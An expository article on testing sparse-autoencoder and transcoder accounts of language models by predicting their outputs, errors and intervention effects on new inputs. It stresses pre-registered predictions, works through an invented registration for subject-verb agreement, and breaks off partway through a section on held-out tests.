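# Testing sparse-autoencoder accounts of a model by predicting its behaviour on new inputs

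## What an SAE-based account says and what it can be asked to predict

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that people can name each part. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. Researchers assemble the named parts into explanations of particular behaviours, such as how a model picks "are" over "is" or adds 36 and 59. People are easily convinced by these explanations, which are hard to check. One way to check an explanation is to use it to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has examined yet, then run the model on those inputs and compare the results with the predictions.

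A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. The individual numbers, or neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to study one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active at once. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

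### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Call the activation h. The encoder, which is the first half of the SAE, turns h into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, … , one for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder holds one direction d for each feature and adds the directions up in those amounts:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

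‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term shrinks as the copy improves. The second, the sparsity penalty, shrinks when fewer features are active or when their activations are weaker. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Some fix the number of features that may be active.

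An example with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let b be zero. The encoder takes the inner product of h with each direction and sets any result below 4 to zero. For h = (3.08, 3.94), the products are 3.08, 3.94 and 5.00, so only feature 3 is active. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the error is (0.08, −0.06). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 for the squared error plus 0.5 for the penalty, or 0.51. Features 1 and 2 together could reconstruct h exactly, but the penalty alone would be 0.1 × (3.08 + 3.94) = 0.702. Training therefore favours using one feature with a small error over using two with no error.

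The reconstruction error of real SAEs is not always small. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as dimensions on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the errors still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. Even errors that make up a small share of the variance can affect behaviour a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

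A transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, approximates a layer's output from its input. Its features therefore replace a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE's features only redescribe the activations at one point in the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps approximate the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward parts of an 18-layer model with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded the most predictable tokens.

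### Labels, circuits and graphs

Training produces directions but doesn't name them. To name a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active and looks for what they have in common. Language models now do much of this analysis. Ameisen and colleagues also label features by their effect on the output. For example, "say DAG" is their label for a feature that raises the probability of the token "DAG".

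Labels of this kind deserve some suspicion because people tend to find the concepts they expect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators interpreted the same direction in BERT, an older language model, very differently depending on which dataset the example texts came from. They also point out that arbitrary directions often yield plausible labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. They count the evidence for it as weak if only hand-picked activating passages support it. They count the evidence as moderate only if the label predicts whether the feature will be active on passages that nobody used to write the label, including passages where the feature should be inactive. A later section covers how the training objective also causes features to misfire.

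Besides labelling features, an account of a behaviour must state which features take part and how they affect one another. Researchers call such a set of connected features a circuit. Marks and colleagues find circuits using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure, m, is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each feature, they estimate how much m would change on the first input if the feature took the value it has on the second. They keep the features with large effects and repeat the procedure for the connections between them. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they approximate the effects with gradients, the slopes of m with respect to each feature. They also include the reconstruction errors as nodes, so the circuit covers the part of the model's activations that the features don't capture.

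An attribution graph is a similar diagram for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues swap transcoder features into the model and add back the errors, so that every activation on that prompt matches the original exactly. They then freeze the attention patterns, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these frozen, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight, and the inputs to any feature are added together. The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20 percent. The researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand.

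For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from the name to features for basketball. Because attention stays frozen, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved.

### Interventions and faithfulness

To find out whether a feature does what the diagram implies, researchers change it and watch the output. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over some dataset. Steering adds a chosen amount of the feature's direction. Patching gives the feature the activation it has on another input. All three fit one formula, in which z′ is the new activation of feature i:

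h′ = h + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the example above, ablating feature 3 leaves only the reconstruction error, (0.08, −0.06). Steering by adding 2 to the feature's activation gives (4.28, 5.54), and patching in an activation of 1 from another input gives (0.68, 0.74). The formula keeps the reconstruction error, and Lamsiyah and colleagues explain why it should. Researchers who replace h with an edited reconstruction also delete the error, so they measure the combined effect of two changes.

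Ablation also yields the most common overall score for a circuit, its faithfulness:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model and C is the circuit. To obtain m(C), Marks and colleagues fix every node outside the circuit at its average value and take the mean of m over the dataset. For m(∅), they fix every node this way, which keeps information about the task in general but removes information about the particular sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance above m(∅) that remains when only the circuit is active. If m(M) is 5, m(∅) is 1 and m(C) is 4, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

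On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of Pythia-70M's performance at matching verbs to subjects. When the researchers used neurons instead of features, recovering half the performance took about 1,500 neurons. The circuit that they annotated in detail covers agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". It has 86 nodes, few enough for people to read, and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it carried about a fifth of the performance. Marks and colleagues left the earliest layers out of the scoring because features there respond to specific words and the held-out sentences contained different ones.

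Another limit of faithfulness is that it measures only whether a circuit's listed parts suffice for the task, not whether their labels are correct. The formula does not include the labels, so shuffling them at random would not change the score.

### Why new inputs matter

An account with sensible labels and a respectable faithfulness score may still describe little beyond the examples it came from. For example, Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. One path in the graph carries the rough size of the answer and another carries its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. One possible explanation is that, without the 6, the model adds the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model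 answered 91.

For Sharkey and colleagues, the general test of an interpretation is whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. They regret that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They also list predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's open problems, because any set of behavioural tests is finite and a model may behave badly only in circumstances the testers did not foresee. Knowledge of the mechanism can help there only if it applies beyond the tested cases. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set the same standard in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They grade claims about features on six levels, and the highest requires an account to predict what would happen under changed conditions it was not fitted to. Changing behaviour by intervening on a feature is enough only for the level below.

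### Outputs, errors and interventions

An SAE-based account can be asked to predict three kinds of thing, the simplest of which is the model's output on a new input. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Its features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. On its account, the model tracks how many characters the line has used, compares that count with the line width, and checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space. In text wrapped at 50 characters, the model should therefore write "tin" if that would bring the line to 46 characters, but start a new line if the next word is "aluminum" and would bring it to 51. The paper also reports character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism, which seem hard to find from the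 model's ordinary behaviour alone.

A model's errors need separate treatment. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, anyone who always predicts the correct answer will match it 95 percent of the time without any account of how it works. Predicting where the model goes wrong is harder to do by luck. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. If the classifier relies on SAE features for gender, it should fail on people who break that pattern. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and the profession only 61.9 percent. In the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, accuracy was 24.4 percent, well below chance. The researchers built in the flaw on purpose, so the example shows what an error prediction looks like more than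 how hard it is to make one.

The last thing an account can be asked to predict is the result of an intervention. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked SAE features by how closely their activity tracked the behaviour, then ablated two of them. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. A gradient computed beforehand closely predicted both results, although Guo and colleagues picked this example after the fact. The gradient comes straight from the model's weights and uses no labels, so its success shows that the effects were predictable, but not whether anyone could have predicted them from a description in words.

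An account that predicts one target correctly may fail on another. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a toy model whose activation has three numbers and whose output is the sum of the last two. Input A has activation (2, 0, 1) and output 1, while input B has activation (0, 0, 0) and output 0. Patching the part of A's activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, as one would expect if that direction carried the answer. But A's second number is zero, so its output comes entirely from the third, which the direction doesn't include. Predicting the output on a new input C, with activation (2, 0, 0), exposes the mistake. C has exactly as much of the supposed feature as A, so the account implies an output of 1, but the model returns 0.

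### A few prompts or a stated range

How much we learn from a prediction's success or failure depends on what the account was meant to cover. An attribution graph covers one prompt. It shows that a mechanism was at work on that prompt, and researchers usually run the confirming interventions on the same prompt. A reader who sees only the successful graphs will also get too favourable a picture of the method. According to Shi and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

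The line-break study extends its account beyond a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues began with a graph for the aluminum prompt, in which two features seemed to respond to position in the line, one at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at 45 to 65. They then took varied prose, stripped out the line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. They averaged each feature's activity by character count and found a family of ten features that together cover the line. This account is systematic because it names a range of inputs and makes a claim about each of them. The researchers mention unusual punctuation and tokenization as cases they did not settle, which limits that range.

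The range of inputs an account covers is easier to state for small, closed tasks. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted when each feature is active across all two-digit problems, and the plots completely describe the features' activity on those problems. The range is harder to state for ordinary language. Marks and colleagues found that their circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlaps heavily with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), but much less with the one for simple sentences. Calling the relative-clause circuit an account of subject–verb agreement would therefore claim too much, and a test on simple sentences might then fail only because the account was labelled too broadly. The prediction should therefore include the range, written down and dated before anyone runs the test.

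## Writing the prediction down before the test

Suppose a researcher explains that a model matches verbs to subjects using a "plural subject" feature. No output can contradict this explanation as it stands, because the researcher could attribute an error such as "The keys is" to the feature being weak on that sentence, to another feature outweighing it, or to the sentence being outside the intended range. The explanation can be tested only once someone specifies which outputs would contradict it, for example by naming 50 sentences on which the model will choose the wrong verb and 350 on which it will choose the right one. Pre-registration means making a dated record of the prediction, the test and the rule for deciding the outcome before seeing any results.

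Tests that an account could fail seem to be uncommon in interpretability. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers, three of them on SAEs or transcoders. None contained a test that could have falsified its causal claims, and seven lacked even a partial check. They picked the papers by hand, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is across the field.

### What to freeze

A registration has to specify the model, the dictionary, the features and their labels, the thresholds, the input generator, the rival predictors, the score, the decision rule and the exclusions. If it leaves any of these open, a researcher with a disappointing result can adjust it, often in good faith.

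A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Pythia-70m, for example, has nine public versions, all trained independently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied an SAE from one version to the others, and in the later layers the SAE reconstructed their activations worse than a constant would. Moving an SAE between an early and a late checkpoint of one training run lowered its explained variance from 0.907 to −0.86, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than a constant. Many models also expect a special token at the start of every text, and omitting it can change the activations. When *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed stored SAE activations without that token, the new values correlated with the old ones at only 0.082, versus 0.978 when the token was included.

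The prediction needs to identify the dictionary just as precisely. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A researcher whose feature fails could therefore search another dictionary for a similar feature that fits the prediction better. The prediction also needs to specify the exact place in the network. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, first planned the sample size from activations entering a layer, although the SAE described activations leaving it. Richards caught the mismatch before collecting the data, recorded the correction and froze the design again.

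The list of features must be fixed before the test because dictionaries are so large. If each of 16,000 features has a 5 percent chance of seeming to track a behaviour by luck, about 800 will. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises this problem with the usual ways of validating features. Labels can also drift after each failed prediction, from "plural" to "plural subject" to "plural subject of a main clause". As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, one description may also fit several unrelated features, so the label should specify what it rules out.

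The same ranking of features can miss most of the known ones or find nearly all of them, depending on the threshold. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) ranked SAE features by their estimated effect on the output and checked how many of 56 features from Marks and colleagues' work on agreement fell above each threshold. The top 1 percent included 24 of them, the top 2 percent included 43, and the top 5 percent included 55.

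The input generator is the procedure that produces the test sentences, including its random seed. Unless it is fixed, a researcher can redraw the sentences after a bad result. Rival predictors also have to be recorded in advance, because almost any account beats a weak enough rival. The choice of score can change which predictor comes out ahead. Chen compared two language models, GPT-4 and a commercial model called Jev, at predicting the activity of 400 neurons (not SAE features) from written descriptions. Jev scored higher on ordinary correlation (0.197 against 0.160). GPT-4 scored slightly higher on rank correlation, which uses only the ordering (0.083 against 0.074), but that difference could have been chance.

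A decision rule defines what result counts as success. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study without SAE features, accuracy on altered arithmetic problems rose by 6.4 points. The pre-registered threshold was 8.25 points, so the researchers recorded the outcome as "unclear". Without the threshold, the gain would probably have looked like a success. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), the researchers corrected their decision rule in four steps after reading the data. They disclose this and treat only the hypothesis and the predictions as pre-registered.

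Exclusions are easy to forget. The registered analysis for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models withhold medical information, excluded empty answers and averaged scores by scenario. The analysis the researchers ran instead gave empty answers from GPT-5.2 a score of 4. They also report that, under the registered rule, five of the six models meet the criterion and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

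### What a date proves

Researchers commonly store a hash of the registration, a short string computed from the file, which changes if anyone edits the file. A hash shows that the file is unchanged but not when it was written, so an outside record helps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a study that was registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before any of the reported outputs were generated. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) relies on a local file instead. Its code will not run if the plan's hash has changed, but the paper does not use the word "preregistration" because no public registry holds the plan.

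Even a reliable date doesn't prove that a prediction was made without seeing the data. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) committed to one criterion when some of the data was already on disk. The timestamps can't show that nobody had read the data, so the paper describes the criterion as declared before analysis, which is a weaker claim than calling it blind. The problem is worse for language models, since anyone with an open model can try 400 sentences in minutes and register a prediction afterwards. One remedy is for a colleague to choose the random seed after the registration date, so that the test sentences don't exist until then.

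### Three ways to derive a prediction

One way to make the prediction is to run the circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it, feeds in a new sentence and takes the circuit's choice of verb as the prediction. Correct predictions show that the listed parts are enough on new inputs. Like faithfulness, they do not test the labels. The method also uses the model's own weights and much of its computation on the test sentence. The test gets weaker as the circuit grows, because a circuit that included the whole model would predict its behaviour perfectly.

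A person can instead reason from the account, using the labels and the stated way the features combine. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer a mathematical case, though it concerns what an SAE learns and not what a language model outputs. They asked when an SAE will cover a family such as apple, banana and pear with one shared "fruit" feature. Suppose k members of the family are present, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how much each member differs from the family direction. Separate features reproduce the activation exactly and cost λk. One shared feature costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

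λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With k = 3 and α² = 0.04, the switch should come at λ = 0.06. In simulations, the switch came within 15 percent of the predicted λ in all 30 settings. This is limited support for the formula, because the simulations compared the same two losses that Zhang and colleagues had used to derive it. When they trained SAEs on the simulated data, the switch came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

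When a person uses the account's description to predict correctly, part of the success may come from the person's general knowledge. Most English speakers would guess, without reading the account, that "The key to the cabinets" makes a model more likely to continue with "are". A fair test needs a comparison group who have not read the account. It also needs the reasoning written as a rule, so that nobody adjusts it sentence by sentence.

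The remaining way is to give a language model the written account and the new input, and ask it what the studied model will do. This is practical for thousands of inputs. If the language model predicts well, and does worse with the wrong text, the account is informative to that language model. Chen ran this control on the labels of 49 SAE features. Jev's predictions of a feature's activity on each token had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.331 when using the feature's own label and 0.013 when using a label shuffled in from another feature. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Labels can therefore carry information about when features are active, but this experiment doesn't test whether an account built from them predicts the model's outputs.

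### Chen's registered tests of label scores

Chen mainly wanted to know whether a label can score well without anyone reading it. Chen looked most closely at fuzzing, a scoring method in which a language model is given a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores the results of many such runs. Chen took 1,001 runs covering 500 features from an SAE on GPT-2 small and reconstructed which tokens had been marked.

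The software marked more tokens in passages where the feature was inactive, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 in active passages. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the inactive passages carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models, which had the labels, reached 0.838. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on active and inactive passages, so guessing gives 0.5. Because counting marks is enough to score well on these items, a high score is poor evidence that a label is right. Chen registered a test of whether the flaw has also put features in the wrong order.

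Another flaw was that most passages were cut so that the feature's strongest activation fell in the middle, so a rule that always picks the middle token scores well. Chen would declare "harm" if scores on these passages correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule than with scores on passages cut at random positions, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The correlation was 0.512 with the middle-token rule and 0.732 with the randomly cut passages, so the recorded verdict was "ranking harm not shown". Chen later planted a similar flaw in real data to test whether the decision rule would detect it. The result was never "harm", but the planted flaw had hardly changed the ranking, so the test's power to detect a real reordering is unknown.

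Several other outcomes were just as inconclusive:

- Chen asked whether the best label for a feature changes with the kind of passage. It changed for 13 of 49 features, but two halves of the same set of passages disagreed about as often. The verdict was "not shown".
- Chen trained a small scorer and agreed to call it a shortcut-taker if it kept half its score with a blank label and lost half on naturally cut passages. It kept 12 percent, so the verdict was again "not shown". Yet the same scorer trained without any labels reached 83 percent of the full score. The registered condition used blank labels that the scorer had never met in training, which made it the worse of the two controls.
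- Chen compared the mark-counting rule's score on two dictionaries. A difference would match a published gap if it was at least 0.03 with an interval excluding zero, and would count as no larger if the interval lay within 0.03 of zero. The difference was −0.028, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.015. This met neither condition, so Chen recorded "not resolved".

Chen also deviated from the plan. For the open model, the plan was to read the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That failed on 21 of 100 trial sequences, so Chen raised the number of tokens to 100 before the full run. For the naturally cut passages, Chen changed the source of the text and how to divide it, and discarded a first set because the strongest activations clustered near the ends. Chen made these three changes before any scoring. Two planned runs with further language models never took place. Chen marks every analysis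 chosen after seeing the data, but will release the registration files only on publication, so readers cannot yet check the dates.

### McCann's four bars

McCann set numerical thresholds for a complete account of a very small transformer that reads sequences of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. The thresholds concern attention heads, other network components and weights, not SAE features. McCann first applied them to the model the account described, then to four other models trained on the same task.

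| What the bar compares | Bar | Model the account describes | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, model against account | divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174, missed | three passed, one missed at 0.00019 |
| Weights, after the best alignment | squared difference below 0.001 | 0, passed by construction | 0.264 to 0.298, all missed |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed by construction | 0.524 to 0.694, all missed |
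| Predicted and measured losses from ablating a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed by construction | the same measurement as patching |

Only the behavioural bar was a real test on the first model, and the model missed it. The error came mostly from nesting depth, where the model spreads its probability over neighbouring depths. McCann reports the miss and keeps the bar unchanged. The model passed the other three bars, but those passes mean little because the account was the trained model itself with its parts annotated, so its weights could not differ from the model's.

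The two correlations show why it matters to fix the method for deriving a prediction before the test. McCann had planned to predict each component's effect from a single gradient. Across five models, those predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.632 and 0.585, far below the threshold. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the path from a component's average value to its actual one. Apart from numerical error, that sum equals the effect of the ablation it is supposed to predict. The correlation of 0.9996 therefore shows only that the arithmetic worked, as McCann says. The results on the other four models, where the predictions failed, are more useful because those predictions were not guaranteed to succeed.

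McCann lists a change in how the small models were trained as the project's only deviation. But the paper also describes the new predictor, a different kind of account from the one first planned, and a test on ten million samples instead of a hundred million. A list of deviations should include all of these.

### Other registered SAE studies

In a study of Gemma 2 2B, Richards measured holonomy, the amount a small frame turns when it is carried around a loop. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The registration allowed four verdicts, depending on where the 95 percent interval fell relative to a 25 percent increase: corroborated if it lay wholly above, falsified if wholly below, inconclusive if it straddled the line, and undefined if no fair comparison was possible. Across 390 passages,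 the planes with two active features had about 26 percent less holonomy, the opposite of the predicted effect, so the prediction was falsified. A second prediction, that holonomy grows with the size of the activation within the plane, was also judged falsified, although its interval included zero. The same verdict therefore covered both a reversal and the absence of any clear effect, which a registration could easily separate.

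*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also has a preregistration document. None of these SAE studies registered a prediction of a language model's choices based on a feature-level account. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) is closer in subject because it concerns sign errors in mathematics, but the targets it fixed in advance are layers and a direction in activation space.

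### Leaving room for exploration

One objection to registering predictions is that interpretability is still exploratory. Researchers find features by looking around, and a registered plan may commit them to a bad measurement. This happened to Zhang and colleagues, who registered a measure of shared features that turned out to depend mainly on how many members a family had.

Their response shows how to explore and still run a fair test. They developed a new measure on 50 families of words, froze it, and applied it to families not used to design it. The theory predicted a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.681 at one layer and −0.933 at another on the original families, and −0.605 and −0.914 on the new ones. Chen also tested a mark-counting rule, which needs no inside information, on new data. The rule scored 0.905 on the features where Chen found it and 0.902 on 500 new ones.

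*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed thirteen predictions from development data and then ran the test data once. Nine of the predictions were correct. One gain of 0.22 on the development data fell to −0.01 on the test data, and without separate test data it would have been counted as a finding.

Researchers need fresh data for each new idea, because a test set they have already looked at can't confirm it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) opened each sealed test set exactly once, and *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) set aside three training seeds for a later replication and never inspected them. A script can write endless new sentences for testing agreement errors, but other kinds of examples are scarce. Chen wanted to confirm the mark-counting rule on Gemma models as well, but found only one more stored run, so that result remains exploratory.

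### An invented registration for subject–verb agreement

This example is invented. After studying 300 sentences, researchers conclude that a model chooses between "is" and "are" by adding up the effects of four SAE features. Two of them record whether the subject is singular or plural, and they raise the log-probability of the matching verb, relative to the other verb, by 5 − 0.5d, where d is the number of words between the subject and the verb. The other two are active only when the word just read is a noun, and they raise the relative log-probability of the verb that matches that noun by 2.5.

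In "The key to the very old and dusty cabinets", seven words follow "key", so d is 7. The subject pushes towards "is" with 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and "cabinets" pushes towards "are" with 2.5, so the model should wrongly choose "are". In "The key to the old cabinets", d is 4, so the model should choose "is", by 3 to 2.5. In "The key that the very old tired guards wanted", d is 7 again, but the last word isn't a noun, so the model should choose "is", by 1.5 to 0. The account therefore predicts an error when the two nouns differ in number, the second noun comes right before the verb, and d is greater than 5.

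| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Range | English fragments with one subject, then a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, then "is" or "are". The account makes no claim about other sentences. |
| Model | Model M, final checkpoint, identified by the hash of its weights. A start-of-text token precedes each fragment, with no other prompt. |
| Dictionary | One SAE with 16,384 features on the output of layer 8, identified by its hash. |
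| Features and labels | 118: the subject is singular. 2046: the subject is plural. 731: the word just read is a singular noun. 5190: the word just read is a plural noun. The list and the wording stay as they are. |
| Derivation and thresholds | A script applies the sums above to the text alone, with strengths 5, 0.5 and 2.5. It does not run the model. |
| Input generator | A script fills templates with nouns absent from the 300 original sentences. It writes 25 fragments for each of 16 combinations: singular or plural subject, singular or plural second noun, phrase or clause, and d = 4 or d = 7. It replaces duplicates. A colleague supplies the seed after the registration date. |
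| Prediction | The model chooses the wrong verb on the 50 fragments with nouns of different number, a prepositional phrase and d = 7. It chooses the right verb on the other 350. |
| Outcome | The model's choice is whichever of "is" and "are" has the higher probability as the next token. A tie counts as right. |
| Rival predictors | (a) No errors at all. (b) An error on each of the 200 fragments whose nouns differ in number. (c) The majority vote of three people who have studied the 300 sentences and the model's answers but have not read the account. |
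| Score | Balanced accuracy: the average of the share of the model's errors that a predictor flags and the share of its right choices that the predictor leaves unflagged. |
| Decision rule | Subtract the best rival's score from the account's. Compute a 95 percent interval by resampling the fragments 10,000 times within the 16 combinations. Supported: the whole interval is above 0.05. Failed: the whole interval is below 0.05, or the model makes fewer than 20 errors. Inconclusive: anything else. |
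| Exclusions | Only fragments for which the software returns no valid probabilities. If there are more than eight, the test is void and the verdict is "unscorable". |
| Record | The researchers post this text and both scripts to a public registry. They run the test once and add any change as a dated amendment, leaving the original in place. |

The account predicts 50 errors, so a nearly perfect model would refute it. The clause about fewer than 20 errors is there to stop researchers from calling the test unscorable in that case. Working out the score belongs with the choice of rivals, and predictions about ablating the four features need their own prespecified analysis. If the account fails, the researchers can use all 400 fragments to revise it, for instance by changing 0.5 to 0.3. The revised account then needs a new registration and a new seed.

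## Choosing inputs the account has not seen

The invented registration tests its account on sentences with new nouns. Test sentences could also be closer to the original 300 or much further from them, and this choice affects which conclusions a success supports. The table lists six levels of novelty for an account built on sentences like "The key to the cabinets", ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

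| Test inputs | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same template | "The key to the shelves", with both nouns familiar from other sentences | The account doesn't depend on the particular sentences behind it. |
| New words | "The letter to the farmers" | The account covers singular and plural subjects in general, not a list of nouns. |
| New templates | "The key that opens the cabinets" | The account covers agreement across more than one construction. |
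| Natural text | An encyclopedia sentence, cut off before its verb | The account works on sentences that nobody designed, at least the common kinds. |
| Another language or format | "La llave de los armarios" | The model uses the same mechanism for the same task in another form. |
| Inputs on which the account expects something odd | "The key to the very old and dusty cabinets", where the invented account expects "are" | The account gives information that the model's usual behaviour does not. |

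The order is only rough. In natural text the verb often comes soon after a short subject, so a sample of it may be easier than a template with a long interruption between them. A failure outside the registered range, such as on Spanish sentences when the account covers only English, doesn't refute the account.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), which predates most work with SAEs, gives evidence that a close match on familiar inputs can mislead. The researchers trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified one layer's attention by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly all new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training.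 On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. The researchers' analysis suggests that such simplifications keep coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer ones that the model needs on harder sequences.

Another simplification made the layer attend to a single token. It matched the original on unseen patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so an account based on it would have missed some of the model's errors. In models trained on Java code, keeping only a few directions gave a worse match on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on Java with deeper nesting. A simplification that matches the model on one kind of new input may therefore not match it on another. None of these experiments used SAE features, but an SAE is also a simplification fitted to a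 particular body of text, so accounts built from its features could fail in the same way.

### New examples and new words

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used SAE and transcoder features to study how Gemma-1 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". They estimated each feature's effect on one batch of prompts, then ran the ablations on a held-out batch from the same task, which is the lowest level of novelty. Circuits of about 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6.

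This shows that the circuits don't depend on one batch of prompts, but it shows less about other kinds of text, because each node is a feature at one type of token, such as the arrow, and most text has no arrows. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar split for circuits made of whole model components rather than SAE features. It uses 1,000 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to score it. The circuit for a task contains the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the single-prompt circuits. The same rule could combine attribution graphs, which each cover one prompt, into an account with a stated range.

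Such a rule works only if the graphs have something in common. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs from cross-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Their graphs explain a probe's score instead of the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and a feature that is rarely active can't predict much. The prompts for each concept also came from the same datasets, so the shared features may partly reflect those datasets.

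The agreement circuit in Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, passed harder tests. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, with no SAE features, and comes from sentences like "The key to the cabinet". To test it, the researchers patch in its activations from the matching sentence with "keys" and measure how far the model's choice of verb moves:

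sufficiency = (G − G′) / (G − G*)

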